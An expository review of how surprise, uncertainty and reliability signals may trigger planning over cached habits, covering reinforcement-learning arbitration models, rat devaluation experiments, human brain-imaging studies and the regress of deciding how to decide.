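# Surprise and uncertainty as triggers for replanning, and whether they end the regress of deciding how to decide

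## The choice between acting on stored values and stopping to plan

An agent, such as a person, animal, robot or computer program, can choose what to do in two ways. It can rely on what it has already learned, which is quick, or it can stop and work out where each option would lead, which is slower but takes account of the current situation. Choosing carefully between the two also takes time and effort. Researchers in neuroscience, psychology, robotics and machine learning have therefore proposed that a simple signal, such as surprise at an event or uncertainty about an answer, can trigger planning without the agent first weighing whether planning is worthwhile.

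A driver going home on a familiar road takes most turns without considering where they lead, but if a bridge is closed, she has to work out another route. Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, studied how people start driving automatically and what makes them stop. They paid 29 people to drive the same simulated rural road in 20 sessions over about three months, and asked them to sound the horn at anything interesting, unusual or hazardous. By the fifth or sixth session, participants were volunteering that they were "going on autopilot". In three sessions the researchers altered the road without warning. In the last of these, 92% of drivers reported that a stretch of the centre line had vanished. Nobody in any session reported the disappearance of a large farm silo, and only two drivers noticed that a direction sign had changed from English to German.

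Charlton and Starkey explain this with their Tandem Model. An unconscious monitoring process compares the scene with stored templates of earlier driving, and while the two match, it can handle most of the task alone. Conscious attention returns when they don't match. The experiment measured what people noticed, not how they valued their options, so it illustrates the two modes more than it tests them. But the model has the parts that matter here: a low-effort default, a more effortful alternative, and an automatic comparison that determines when to switch between them.

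### Cached values, planning and what thinking is worth

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take, gives the two modes a precise form. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe the fast mode as caching: the agent attaches to each action a single number, its cached value, which summarises how much reward tends to follow in the long run. Planning, or tree search in their terms, builds that number at the moment of choice by chaining together predictions about what each step will lead to. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, then

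Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum runs over all the situations that might follow, and the maximum picks the best action a′ available there. A caching agent reads the left-hand side from memory. A planning agent computes the right-hand side, which contains further values that it must expand in the same way until it reaches an end point where the reward is known. With two possible turns at each of ten junctions there are already 1,024 routes to consider.

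Using a cached value takes little computation, but the value can be out of date when the reward changes. Experimenters show this by training hungry rats to press a lever for food, making the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then testing the lever with no food delivered. Moderately trained rats press much less, while rats with long training on one lever and one food go on pressing. Their persistence is consistent with a cached value learned when the food was good, since such a value doesn't represent the food itself. Psychologists call the two kinds of control goal-directed and habitual, and computer scientists call them model-based and model-free.

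Planning is not always the best choice. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) defines the net value of a way of deciding as the value of the resulting outcome minus the cost of the resources used, mainly time and attention. Rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action to choose, assigns each one a similar quantity called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value, and act when none does.

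Suppose the driver's usual route takes 30 minutes, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that she would find a route ten minutes faster if she pulled over to plan. The expected gain is two minutes. If planning takes one minute, she saves a minute on average and should pull over. If it takes three, she loses a minute on average and should keep driving. The gain comes entirely from the chance that she changes her route, so planning would gain her nothing if she would take the usual route whatever she learned about the local roads.

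### The regress

The example gave the driver both figures, the 20% chance and the ten minutes, but a real agent has to estimate them. It can estimate what planning would find by sketching some of the alternatives, but that is already planning and takes the same time and computation. Or it can recall how much planning has helped on similar occasions, but that estimate is itself a cached value, with the usual weakness of reflecting the conditions under which the agent learned it. Boureau and colleagues write that working out exactly how much planning would help and how much computation it would take "raises a problem of infinite regress", especially since the purpose was to find out whether less computation would do.

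The same difficulty arises in language models. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2024 training method that rewards each chain of reasoning by how much it raises the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word). Models trained this way learned to write short chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. But the gain can be measured only during training, when the correct answer is available. In use, the model relies on the stored result of that earlier calculation, which is what it learned about how much thinking to give problems of that kind.

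David Thorstad, a philosopher who works on bounded rationality (the question of how agents with limited time and ability should reason), sets the regress out as a ladder of decision problems. The example in Thorstad (2022), *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, is saving for retirement:

- D0 is the decision itself: how many dollars to put away this year.
- D1 adds the choice of a procedure for settling D0, since one can calculate at length, follow a rule of thumb, or just pick a figure.
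- D2 adds the choice of how to choose a procedure.
- D3 adds the choice of how to make that choice, and so on without end.

Each step up the ladder seems to improve on the last as D1 improved on D0, by including an option that the agent really has and the simpler description left out. But the time and effort required rise quickly, and the benefits soon shrink. Thorstad argues that a solution should identify which of these problems the agent actually faces, show that in typical cases there is a rational thing to do in it, and make it plausible that limited agents face a problem of that kind. His own solution is to judge the action, the deliberation and the choice of deliberation separately, each by its own results. He also points out that the ladder describes the agent's problem and need not describe its thinking, so an agent that never climbs the ladder could still be criticized for not doing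 so.

One level of deciding how to think can still be worth the extra computation. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave AI agents an explicit step for deciding how to use their computing budget, and this improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. But the paper also notes that as an agent's runs grow longer, deciding what work is worth doing "becomes work in its own right". Current models also don't make such decisions reliably on their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites research from the same year which found that reasoning models dividing a shared token budget among several problems respond only weakly to how many points each problem is worth.

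### Letting a signal decide

Under the proposal studied here, an agent starts planning when a signal crosses a threshold, instead of weighing whether planning is worthwhile. Ideally the signal is a by-product of acting. For example, a driver who steers by predicting the next stretch of road gets an error signal whenever the prediction is wrong, with little extra computation. Comparing that error with a fixed threshold doesn't require evaluating options or forecasting what planning would find. Similarly, a thermostat turns on the boiler without considering the price of gas. Boureau and colleagues suggest a related shortcut that replaces the exact benefits and drawbacks of planning with rough running estimates, such as using average recent reward to estimate the value of time.

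Four kinds of signal recur in the literature, and authors do not always keep them apart.

**Surprise** measures how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions. The most widely used is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed:

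surprise = −log p(observation)

If the driver gives a probability of 0.99 to the bridge being open and 0.01 to it being closed, then an open bridge carries 0.01 bits of surprise (taking logarithms to base 2) and a closed one 6.6 bits. A threshold of 3 bits would start planning at any event she thought less likely than one in eight. For a second driver, who heard about roadworks on the radio and gave the closure a probability of 0.8, the same barrier carries only 0.3 bits, too little to start planning. Surprise depends on who is predicting and what they are predicting. The state prediction error, 1 − p, measures how unexpected the situation after an action is, where p is the probability the driver gave to that situation, and it ranks events exactly as Shannon surprise does. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted.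 An unexpectedly closed bridge with an equally fast detour beside it produces a large state prediction error and hardly any reward prediction error, so a trigger based on the first would start planning and one based on the second would not.

**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge, whereas noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness that remains however much the agent learns. In an example from Daw and colleagues, an action is rewarded at random half the time. Once the agent has established that the probability is 50%, it is not uncertain about the action's value at all. Each outcome still carries one bit of surprise, even after a thousand trials. A trigger that does not distinguish this noise from epistemic uncertainty will therefore keep prompting the agent to plan when planning cannot help.

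Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In Young's example, a hidden fair coin determines what happens in region 1, but all the agent's data come from region 0, where the coin has no influence. No amount of data from region 0 reduces the agent's ignorance about region 1, though a single observation in region 1 would remove it. Similarly, the driver can't learn whether the ferry runs on Sundays by crossing the bridge more often, but she can check the timetable. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some way of getting information. This also applies to planning, which collects no new data and so can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from not having worked out the implications of what one already knows. By thinking, the driver can work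 out which of two known detours is shorter, but not whether the ferry is running. A trigger that responds to both kinds of ignorance in the same way will sometimes start planning when the agent should look instead. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes deriving measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and the losses attached to it, which brings them closer to the value of computation.

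**Unfamiliarity** is how rarely the agent has met anything like the current input. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those used to train or calibrate a system. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) separates unfamiliarity from surprise with the example of a missing fridge. The kitchen without it is new to you either way, but it is surprising only if your flatmate sent the fridge for repair without telling you. The paper measures novelty as the negative logarithm of how often a situation has come up so far, whatever preceded it, whereas surprise depends on the previous situation and the action taken. Familiar things can also be surprising. In the paper's experiment, 12 people learned to find their way through a set of images to a goal, and the researchers then secretly swapped two of the images, so that familiar images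 appeared where nobody expected them.

**Doubt about one's own answer** can arise without a strange input or a failed prediction. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Thorstad cites evidence that people are slower and less confident on problems like this than on versions without the tempting wrong answer, which suggests that they have some sign of their error even when they don't act on it.

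These signals also arrive at different times. An agent can detect uncertainty about a value or an unfamiliar input before it acts, in time to prevent a mistake. Doubt arises after the agent has a candidate answer but before it commits to it. Surprise at an outcome comes after the action, when the driver may already have passed the last exit before the bridge, so it can improve only the next choice. How much the delay matters depends on how easily the agent can recover. Oh and Gobet report that language models lose nearly 20% in accuracy when they start on a poor line of reasoning, because later checking seldom corrects the error. They argue for monitoring before the model starts to write, though they have not tested their design.

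### Three questions for any trigger

The mechanisms that researchers have proposed differ a great deal in detail, but one can put the same three questions to each of them.

An agent can compare a surprise or uncertainty signal with a threshold in one step, but someone or something had to set the threshold and choose what the signal measures. If the agent has to deliberate about those choices, the regress has only moved to them and has not ended.

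An agent can be surprised by a change of situation only if it has a model that predicts what will happen, and a good predictive model may be most of what planning needs. Xu and colleagues found that their participants' choices fitted an account on which people maintain a model of the world mainly to detect surprising moments, which speed up the learning of new values, and only rarely use it to plan. If that is right, surprise takes little extra computation only for an agent that keeps such a model anyway, and it can trigger faster learning as well as planning.

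A trigger for replanning can miss, failing to start planning when the stored answer is wrong, or raise a false alarm, starting unnecessary planning when the stored answer is fine. Thorstad notes that a sensible agent must accept some of both, since the only way to rule out misses is to override the stored answer every time. Which errors a trigger makes depends on what experience has tuned it to detect. Charlton and Starkey's drivers, who drove the same road repeatedly over several months, came to spot a missing centre line from further away, at about 20 metres on average by session 19 against 7 in session 3. But in session 19, 21% of them reported a new sign warning of pedestrians, compared with 63% of people driving the road for the first time that day.

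## Comparing how uncertain the stored value and the planned value are

Daw and colleagues tried to explain why long training shifts rats from planning to cached values, and why in some experiments it does not. They proposed that the brain estimates each action's value both ways, tracks how uncertain each estimate is, and acts on the more certain one.

### Two distributions for one value

In this model a reward either comes or doesn't, so an action's value is the probability that reward will eventually follow if the agent chooses well afterwards. Each system represents that value as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The distribution is wider when the data are consistent with a larger range of values, and its variance measures the epistemic uncertainty.

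The planning system learns from experience how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and which end points bring reward. To value a lever press, it searches forward from the press to the delivery of food, and then to entering the food magazine, the recess where the food arrives. This estimate is uncertain partly because limited experience may have given the system an inaccurate model of the task. The search also introduces errors, since in a realistic task it has to skip some possible paths. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as computational noise, which adds to the variance at every step of the search.

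The caching system stores a distribution for each action in each situation. After each step, it adjusts that distribution toward the one stored for the situation that followed, a shortcut called bootstrapping. Reading out a stored value adds almost no noise, but learning is slow. When a rat first finds food in the magazine, the cached value of entering the magazine rises, but the value of pressing the lever rises only over later trials. The planning system can immediately apply the same observation to every action that leads to the magazine.

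The model then compares the two variances, separately for each action:

value used = mean of the planned distribution, if its variance is the smaller

value used = mean of the cached distribution, otherwise

Suppose the planned value of a lever press is 0.8 with a variance of 0.02, and the cached value is 0.6 with a variance of 0.01. The agent uses 0.6 because the rule is to use the more reliable estimate, even if it is lower. A different rule could average the two, for example by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, which would give 0.67 here. Once every action has a value Q, the agent picks among them with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β makes it choose the action with the highest Q more consistently.

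More experience would normally keep reducing the uncertainty, but the agent expects the task to change, so it gives observations less weight as they age and in effect relies on a limited number of recent ones. Both variances therefore level off above zero, and the cache's stays higher because caching extracts less information from each observation.

### What the model explains

The table compares the main findings from rats with the simulations. All the tests took place without food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing the lever now led to something they disliked. Pressing the lever is a distal action because other actions must follow before the reward, while entering the food magazine is proximal because the reward comes directly after it.

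| Training | Action | Rats' behaviour after devaluation | Smaller variance in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, one lever, one food | Lever press (distal) | Falls sharply | Planning |
| Extensive, one lever, one food | Lever press (distal) | Hardly changes | Cache |
| Extensive, one lever, one food | Magazine entry (proximal) | Falls | Planning |
| Extensive, two actions, two foods | Lever press or chain pull (distal) | Falls | Planning |

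In the simulations, the cached and planned values start equally uncertain, but the planned values soon become more certain because planning makes better use of scarce data. The gap narrows as rewarded trials accumulate. Valuing the lever press takes one more step of search than valuing the magazine entry, and the noise from that step eventually makes the planned value of the lever press less certain than the cached one. For the magazine entry, the planned value stays more certain however long training lasts. With two actions and two foods, the agent divides its experience among more situations and has fewer recent observations of each, so conditions still favour planning even after long training.

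The evidence for the third row is weaker than for the others. The difference in magazine entries reached statistical significance only when researchers pooled the rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other published studies have looked at magazine entries after long training. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the pattern of results, not the exact response rates. The change to habit in their simulations depends on the computational noise, whose size they assumed. Without this noise, the planning system would be at least as certain as the cache throughout.

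Lesion studies give independent support for two systems working in parallel. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habit, stay sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Lesions to a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, bring planning back in rats that had already formed a habit, so those rats had kept the knowledge needed to plan. These results show that either system can take over from the other, but not that the healthy brain chooses between them by comparing variances. Daw and colleagues describe the evidence on where such a comparison might happen as limited.

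### The search comes before the comparison

The rule can't save the agent the work of planning, because the agent has to plan before it can apply the rule. The planned value's variance includes noise from every step of the search, and the agent gets the distribution itself by searching. The rule can still improve accuracy, which was its purpose, because it discards a planned value that is less reliable than the stored one. But in this model the only drawback of computation is inaccuracy, and there is no penalty for the time spent searching.

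This is the main criticism in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011). If the planning system searches on every trial, training should not make choices faster. Yet rats at the fork of a T-shaped maze often pause and turn their heads from one arm to the other, and they do this much less after long training. Many researchers interpret this behaviour as deliberation. When people practise a new movement, brain activity also shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate nucleus to the motor cortex and putamen, which would be odd if planning continued as before.

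Daw and colleagues had suggested a remedy in their discussion, though they didn't simulate it. The agent could search part of the way along a path and use a cached value for the rest. The driver might think through the next two junctions and then rely on her memory of how long the remaining journey usually takes. At each stage the agent would compare uncertainties and weigh the likely time or energy of searching one step further against the expected gain in accuracy, then either continue the search or use the cache. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* supports the first half of the idea, concluding from an experiment that people build cached values directly into their planning.

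Stopping a search early saves the remaining steps. But weighing the gain from one more step against the computation it takes means estimating the value of computation again, for a smaller piece of thinking. The agent would need to know how much the next step is likely to reduce its uncertainty before taking it, so the regress returns at every step unless a quick estimate can replace that knowledge.

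### Consulting the cache first

Keramati and colleagues obtain such an estimate from the cache alone. Their agent calculates from the stored distributions how much it would gain, on average, by learning an action's exact value. It starts planning only if that gain outweighs the time planning would take. The calculation comes from *Bayesian Q-learning*, by Dearden, Friedman and Russell, who used it to decide which actions were worth trying. Keramati and colleagues use it to decide whether to think an action through before choosing.

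Learning an exact value helps only if it changes the choice. Let Q₁ be the highest of the cached means and Q₂ the second highest, and let x be the true value of the action in question. Then

gain(x) = x − Q₁, if the action is not the current favourite and x is above Q₁

gain(x) = Q₂ − x, if the action is the current favourite and x is below Q₂

gain(x) = 0, in every other case

The agent doesn't know x, so it averages the gain over the cached distribution p(x). The result is the value of perfect information, or VPI:

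VPI = ∫ gain(x) p(x) dx

and the agent plans if

VPI > R̄ × τ

where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes. Their product is the reward the agent could expect to earn elsewhere while it deliberates.

Suppose two actions have stored means of 10 and 9, and the agent is deciding whether to calculate the second action's value by planning. Its stored value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. There is a 31% chance that its true value is above 10, and when it is, the second action beats the first by 1.28 on average. The VPI is about 0.31 × 1.28, or 0.40. If the agent earns 0.5 units of reward per second and planning takes a fifth of a second, it forgoes 0.1 units of reward by planning. This is less than the VPI, so it plans. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the second action's true value would have to be more than five standard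 deviations above its mean to change the choice. The VPI is then about 0.00000001, so the agent takes the first action without planning.

With these means and this cost, the rule triggers planning when the cached standard deviation exceeds about 1.07. This threshold changes with the means and the cost. If the second action's mean were 6 instead of 9, even a standard deviation of 2 would give a VPI of only 0.02, because the action would probably still be worse. If both means were 10, a standard deviation of 0.3 would give a VPI of 0.12, enough to trigger planning. A richer environment raises the threshold because each second spent planning forgoes more reward. Comparing the variances ignores both the gap between the means and the cost of planning.

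In simulations of the lever experiment, Keramati and colleagues gave the agent either 40 or 240 training trials before devaluing the food. After 40 trials, the VPI was still above the cost, so the agent was planning and changed its behaviour immediately. In the longer training, the agent had stopped planning after almost 100 trials, and at first it kept choosing the lever. As the test continued without food, the average reward fell, which lowered the cost of time, and the cached values of the two actions moved closer together. Eventually the VPI exceeded the cost and planning resumed. The model therefore predicts that overtrained animals will begin to deliberate some time after the devaluation. It also reproduces the finding that people's reactions slow down after the rules of a task reverse and speed up again with practice.

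The two models make different predictions for cases that nobody had tested when the 2011 paper appeared. If a rat can choose between two levers whose foods differ greatly in value, Keramati and colleagues expect a habit to form, because the cached values soon make clear which lever is better. As they read the variance comparison, it predicts that planning will persist. They also proposed making only the planning system less certain, by placing a rat a few times in one arm of a maze where food now arrives at random. Comparing variances should then favour habit, whereas their own rule doesn't include the planner's uncertainty and should leave planning in control.

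Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013), in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, proposed a related design with one controller instead of two competing ones. It chooses from cached values by default and runs mental simulations only when the uncertainty of those values and the difference between them make simulation worthwhile. The simulations update the cached values, which then determine the choice, so the agent never has to choose between the answers of two controllers.

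### What planning is assumed to deliver

The VPI is the gain from *perfect* information, and Keramati and colleagues assume that planning provides it. They call this their most challenging assumption. At the start of a new task the cached values are very uncertain, so the VPI is high, but the planning system has no information about the task either, so consulting it wastes time. Conversely, spoken instructions can make a person's plans much more accurate without changing the cached values, and the rule doesn't account for this improvement. Planning is imperfect even in the simulations, because the planner searches only three steps ahead and uses cached values for the rest.

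Dearden and colleagues point out that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what real information is worth, so treating it as the value of planning will tend to produce false alarms. In the example above, suppose the planned value of the second action had an error with a standard deviation of 2. The expected gain would then be about 0.20 instead of 0.40, still enough to justify planning. With a standard deviation of 4, it would drop to about 0.06, below the cost of 0.1, but the agent would plan anyway because its rule contains no term for the planner's error. Misses occur when the variance stored with the cached value is too small for the actual error, so the agent does not start planning.

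The assumption does let the agent decide whether to search without searching first. The agent can compute the VPI in one step from an exact formula, and it uses running averages of past rewards and past deliberation times to estimate the reward it would forgo by searching. Updating the cached variances takes more computation, but the agent does this after each choice, so it doesn't delay the choice. The agent performs the same calculation every time, so it never has to decide whether the calculation is worthwhile. How well this works depends on the variances and averages it has learned.

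### Tests in people and animals

An experiment by Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, tested whether people plan more in the conditions where planning should have the greater advantage in accuracy. Their analysis gives a simple formula for each system's uncertainty when an action leads at random to one of two places:

planning: [σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

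caching: [σ√(σ² + d² + 4ε²) + σ²] / 2

Here σ is how much the true rewards drift from one trial to the next, ε is the noise in each reward the agent sees, and d is the difference between the rewards in the two places. The cache averages over both places, so d acts on it like extra noise. With σ = 0.1, d = 1 and ε = 0, the cache's variance is 0.055, more than five times the planner's 0.010. When ε rises to 0.5, the cache's variance is 0.076 and the planner's is 0.055, so the planner loses most of its relative advantage. Planning should therefore be most useful when rewards change quickly and the agent can observe them accurately.

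Fifty people each made 500 analysed choices in a game with four situations and two actions, under different combinations of drift and noise. To tell caching from planning, the researchers checked which earlier rewards affected each choice. A cached value depends on the reward that last followed the action, even after an unusual transition, while a planned value depends on the latest reward from the place where the action normally leads. As the analysis predicted, people relied less on cached values when drift was higher and less on planning when noise was higher. This shows that the balance between the systems depends on the statistics of the task, but people could achieve that balance without comparing two variances at each choice. Simon and Daw also stress that accuracy matters only through the reward it brings. When drift or noise is extreme, both systems choose almost at random, so a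 difference in variance hardly affects the result.

More recent work complicates the rule that two actions with two foods preserve planning. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, trained rats on two levers that appeared in turn, each with its own food. For one group a press could earn food every 15 seconds on average, and for the other every 90 seconds. After 15 sessions the first group had earned about 1,400 rewards and kept pressing for a food that had been made unpleasant to them, while the second had earned about 470 and pressed less. A further experiment swapped the totals, and both groups pressed less for the devalued food. Habit thus appeared only when rewards were both frequent and numerous.

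Hu and colleagues explain this by how strongly the rate of pressing and the rate of reward vary together during training. The pattern also fits Keramati and colleagues' rule, in which frequent rewards mean that more reward is missed while deliberating, and long experience makes cached values more certain. The comparison of variances has no term for the rate of reward. However, the pattern fits Keramati and colleagues' rule only qualitatively. The levers never appeared together, and in the first experiment the difference between the groups' devaluation effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

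The effect of long training that these models set out to explain is in doubt in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three preregistered experiments from 2025 in which participants spent three days learning that pressing a key made a reward more likely. When the relationship reversed, they cut back on pressing just as much as people with less training. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, from 2026, notes that other recent studies have also failed to find a consistent link between training and habit. It did find stronger habits after more training, by measuring how slowly people abandoned a practised response under time pressure. Habit should appear under those conditions if people weigh the benefit of planning against the time it takes.

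Some apparent habits may also be a product of the method. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a person who keeps working for a reward may still be planning if researchers haven't made the reward unappealing enough.

Other recent models change what the agent compares. One version in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) treats habit as a tendency to repeat past sequences of actions, with no stored value. The influence of this tendency can change when it conflicts with the goal-directed preference, but the agent must already have that preference to detect the conflict, so it again has to search before comparing. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model, proposed with the help of an automated method, in which the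 weight given to planning changes from trial to trial, depending partly on the agent's average uncertainty about what follows each action. The agent can compute this uncertainty from counts of past transitions, so it learns something about the planner's reliability without running a search.

### A learned version in artificial agents

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an artificial agent that also runs its fast mode first. Four neural networks, trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, each propose an action, and their outputs give an uncertainty score. Another network takes this score, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice as inputs, and selects whether the agent acts at once or plans over a short, medium or long horizon. This network was trained by trial and error to minimize the time taken to reach the goal. Each action took one unit of time, and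 planning took half a unit for every step ahead.

The agent was faster than every fixed strategy in all five simulated environments. In one, where a robot arm had to reach around obstacles, the agent averaged 12.2 time units, compared with 30.0 for the best fixed strategy. When planning took more time, the agent planned less often. When the fast networks kept learning from the planner's actions, their uncertainty fell and the agent eventually stopped planning. Like Keramati and colleagues, Labiosa and Hanna gave the planner an accurate model of the world, so the experiments don't show what the agent would do if its plans could be wrong.

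The score is also a less precise signal than the VPI. For tasks with separate moves, such as pushing boxes on a grid, it measures how evenly the networks' combined probabilities are spread over the available moves. It is therefore high when the networks disagree, but also when they all agree that two moves are equally good and planning would gain nothing. Removing the score raised the average time across the five environments from 24.1 units to 36.8. Removing the agent's memory of its last few readings instead raised it to 43.5, mostly because of the box-pushing task, where a wrong move can be impossible to undo. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that without this history the agent could not tell whether its fast mode was making progress.

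## Keeping a running score of recent prediction errors

Comparing variances and estimating the value of perfect information both require the agent to store a probability distribution for every action in every situation, and keeping them all up to date takes a good deal of computation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, point out that cached values are used to save computation, so an arbiter (whatever settles how much control each system gets) must not use up those savings.

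Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, proposed an arbiter that needs less computation. It tracks each system's reliability, a running score of how accurate that system's recent predictions have been. This takes little extra work because the arbiter only has to tally prediction errors that both systems already compute in order to learn. The cached system uses the reward prediction error to adjust its values, and the planner uses the state prediction error to adjust its model of the world.

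### How the arbiter computes the scores

Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, a doctoral thesis from O'Doherty's laboratory, sets out the formulas. For the cached system, the arbiter keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of the reward prediction errors, ignoring whether the reward was better or worse than expected. After each new error,

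new Ω = Ω + η × (|reward prediction error| − Ω)

where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the latest error counts. The reliability of the cached system is then

x = (M − Ω) / M

where M is the largest reward prediction error so far. If M is 10 cents and errors have lately averaged 1 cent, x is 0.9. If the rewards change and the average rises to 7 cents, x falls to 0.3.

The planner's score starts from the state prediction error, which is one minus the probability it gave to what followed. The arbiter sorts these errors into two kinds, treating any error below a tolerance as zero. Ding's formula divides the estimated frequency of each kind by the variance of that estimate, and then takes the share belonging to the zero errors. With only two kinds of error the variances are equal and cancel, which leaves

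y = (1 + n) / (2 + N)

where N is the number of transitions counted and n is the number that the planner predicted to within the tolerance. If it predicted six of the last eight, y is 7/10, or 0.7.

These scores leave out some of what the variances captured. Each system has a single score for all actions, so the scores can't explain why an overtrained rat would keep planning its entries to the food magazine while it presses the lever out of habit. They also mix noise with epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an action earns 10 cents at random half the time and nothing otherwise, and the cached system has learned its exact value, 5 cents. Every outcome still produces an error of 5 cents, so with M at 10 cents the system's reliability settles at 0.5.

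### From two scores to one weight

The arbiter turns the scores into a weight on planning, P, which lies between 0 and 1. Control flows from the cached system to the planner at rate a, and back at rate b:

dP/dt = a(1 − P) − bP

a = A / (1 + exp(Bx))

b = A / (1 + exp(By))

Here A scales both rates and B sets how sharply they respond to reliability. Because x appears in the formula for a, control leaves the cached system faster when that system has been predicting badly. Likewise, control leaves the planner faster when y is low. If both scores stay constant, the flows eventually balance and P settles at

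P = a / (a + b)

With A = 2, B = 4 and a planner reliability of 0.7, b is about 0.115. If the cached system's reliability is 0.9, a is about 0.053 and P settles at 0.32. If that reliability drops to 0.3, a rises to about 0.463 and P settles at 0.80. The agent then multiplies each action's planned value by P and its cached value by 1 − P, and adds the two. An action with a planned value of 0.8 and a cached value of 0.6 is worth 0.66 in the first case and 0.76 in the second.

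The weight P changes gradually, and it changes faster when predictions are failing. If one trial counts as one unit of time, P rises from 0.32 to 0.53 in the first trial after the cached system's reliability drops to 0.3, and reaches 0.72 after three trials. A change in the other direction would be slower, because with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, P closes only about 15% of the remaining gap on each trial.

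If A and B are the same in both directions, equal scores give the two systems equal control. The researchers' version is biased toward the cached system, to allow for the greater effort of planning. Doubling A in the formula for b, for example, would give the planner a weight of only a third when the scores are equal. Ding reports that simulations of the model reproduce the classic shift from planning to habit. As training goes on, reward prediction errors shrink, x rises and the cached system gains control.

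This arbiter adjusts how much influence the planned values have. It has no threshold at which planning starts, so it is not strictly a trigger.

### Separating the two scores in the brain

Lee and colleagues tested the model with a task in which each system's predictions could fail separately. Participants made two left-or-right choices in a row to reach a coloured coin. In some periods every coin was worth money. In others only one colour was, and that colour could change, so values cached from earlier trials often predicted the reward badly. The researchers also varied how predictably each choice led to the next situation. Sometimes the two possible results had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and sometimes they were equally likely, which made state prediction errors large.

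People's choices looked more like planning when only one colour counted and when the transitions were predictable, as the model implies. Brain scans showed that activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, tracked the reliability of both systems. Lee and colleagues also found a signal there that matched the result of comparing the two reliabilities.

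Kim and colleagues made planning harder in a second way, by varying the number of options. In their study, 24 people did a similar task, 22 of them in a scanner. The first choice always had two options, while the second had either two or four. Three kinds of token changed in value on every trial, which gave people a reason to plan, and the transition probabilities again switched between 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5 without warning. The researchers expected that four options would make planning too hard and that people would go back to using cached values.

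They fitted 117 versions of the arbitration model to the choices, and the best one contradicted that expectation: more options moved more control from the cached system to the planner. Less predictable transitions reduced planning, and the cached system took over when transitions were unpredictable and there were four options. Kim and colleagues suggest that people plan harder as a task gets harder, until it exceeds their capacity to plan. However, the extra options also gave the cached system less practice with each one, which may explain some of the shift towards planning.

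In this experiment the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex most closely tracked the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time, though less strongly when there were four options. That signal can't direct control alone, because a high value could equally reflect a good planner or a good cache. It would have to work with the comparison signal from 2014. Scans also show only that activity correlates with a quantity in the model, and Kim and colleagues say it is unknown how neurons might carry out the arbitration.

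The region's role may be wider than deciding when to plan. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found related signals in the lateral prefrontal cortex when people weighed their own predictions against an adviser's, although the pattern depended on which source they favoured. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* fitted reliability-based models to data from monkeys learning the values of both stimuli and actions. Neither system in the monkey study had to plan, so keeping score of predictions could be a general way to weigh sources of information against each other.

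### When surprise reduces planning

A simple surprise trigger starts planning when an unexpected situation appears. In the running-score model, the same event makes planning less likely, because a state prediction error is evidence that the planner is unreliable.

Suppose the driver finds the bridge closed but an equally fast detour beside it. The cached system's score stays at, say, 0.9. If the planner had correctly predicted all of the last eight transitions, its score before the closure was also 0.9, and with A = 2 and B = 4 the weight on planning was 0.50. When the failure to predict the closure replaces one of those eight successes, the planner's score drops to 0.8 and the weight on planning eventually falls to 0.40. The weight would rise only if the closure also made the journey much longer or shorter than she expected.

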